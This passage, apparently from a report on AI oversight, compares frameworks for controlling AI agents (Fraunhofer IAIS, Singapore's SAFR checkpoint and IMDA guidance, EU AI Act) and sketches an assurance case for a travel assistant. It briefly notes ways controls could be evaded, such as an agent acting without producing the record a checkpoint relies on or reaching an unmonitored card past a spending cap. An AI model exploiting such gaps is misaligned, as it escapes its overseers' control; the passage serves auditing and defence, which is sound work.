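Several schemes help organisations assess or build human control, but they differ in how much testing they require. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for developers and auditors, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS first published in 2021. Its part on autonomy and control covers two risk areas: how people and the AI application divide tasks, and whether users are informed and empowered. For each area, the assessor works through a risk analysis, criteria, measures and an overall assessment. This structure has room for test results, but it mainly organises the assessment. A buyer who receives a completed assessment should check whether the evidence for each measure is a test or only a description.

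In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for AI agents in finance that it developed with financial institutions and technology companies. A summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), describes a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Software confirms the agent's identity and compares the proposed action with the institution's rules. It then denies the action, escalates it, carries it out automatically or "observes" it, meaning it allows the action but flags it for monitoring. A tamper-evident log records each decision.

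SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. As the two firms describe it, SAFR specifies how to enforce and record decisions, but neither firm mentions a test of how often those decisions are right. The log could still supply some of the five measures, such as the number of escalations. It can't supply the share of harmful actions stopped, because a harmful action that the checkpoint wrongly allowed looks the same in the log as any other allowed action. To measure that share, an auditor would have to submit actions known to be harmful and count how many the checkpoint stops.

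According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can add SAFR to their systems by having the agent produce a record before each action or by having a gateway intercept the agent's calls to other systems. If the institution relies on the agent's own records, the auditor should also test what happens when the agent acts without producing one.

IMDA's framework comes closest to testing performance. It advises organisations to test whether an agent completes its tasks, asks for human approval when it should, uses the right tools with the right permissions, and handles errors. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is effective. But it gives no method or pass mark for these audits, so a company that tests its overseers with 1,000 planted harmful actions and one that only holds a meeting about its procedures could both say they had followed the advice. Article 14 of the EU's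 AI Act similarly lists what overseers must be able to do but not how often they must succeed.

Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) summarises the case studies IMDA added to the framework in May 2026. Dayos, a company that automates office work, lets its IT-support agent reset passwords without approval but audits the resets every two weeks. The agent needs approval for riskier fixes and may not change permissions at all. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems, and tested the safeguards against possible attacks. These practices are sensible, but the summary gives no error rates for either organisation, so a buyer can't tell how well the controls worked.

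A buyer can ask for more than any of these schemes requires by demanding an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that it links each claim to evidence and states the assumptions behind it. Such cases often inform the approval of systems in aviation, defence and healthcare, and Britain's offshore industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. For the travel assistant, part of the case might look like this:

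| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't spend more than $40 on a trip | Attempts to exceed the cap, all rejected | It can't reach another card or account |
| The assistant rarely writes to colleagues without the user's informed consent | The share of planted messages that users refused, with its 95% interval | The model, the prompts and the users resemble those in the test |

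The employer can challenge each row separately. If it finds a second card stored on the travel site, the first claim fails, no matter how many payments the cap rejected in the test. If the maker replaces the model, the maker must repeat the test with planted messages, but the evidence for the cap still holds if the code that enforces the cap hasn't changed.
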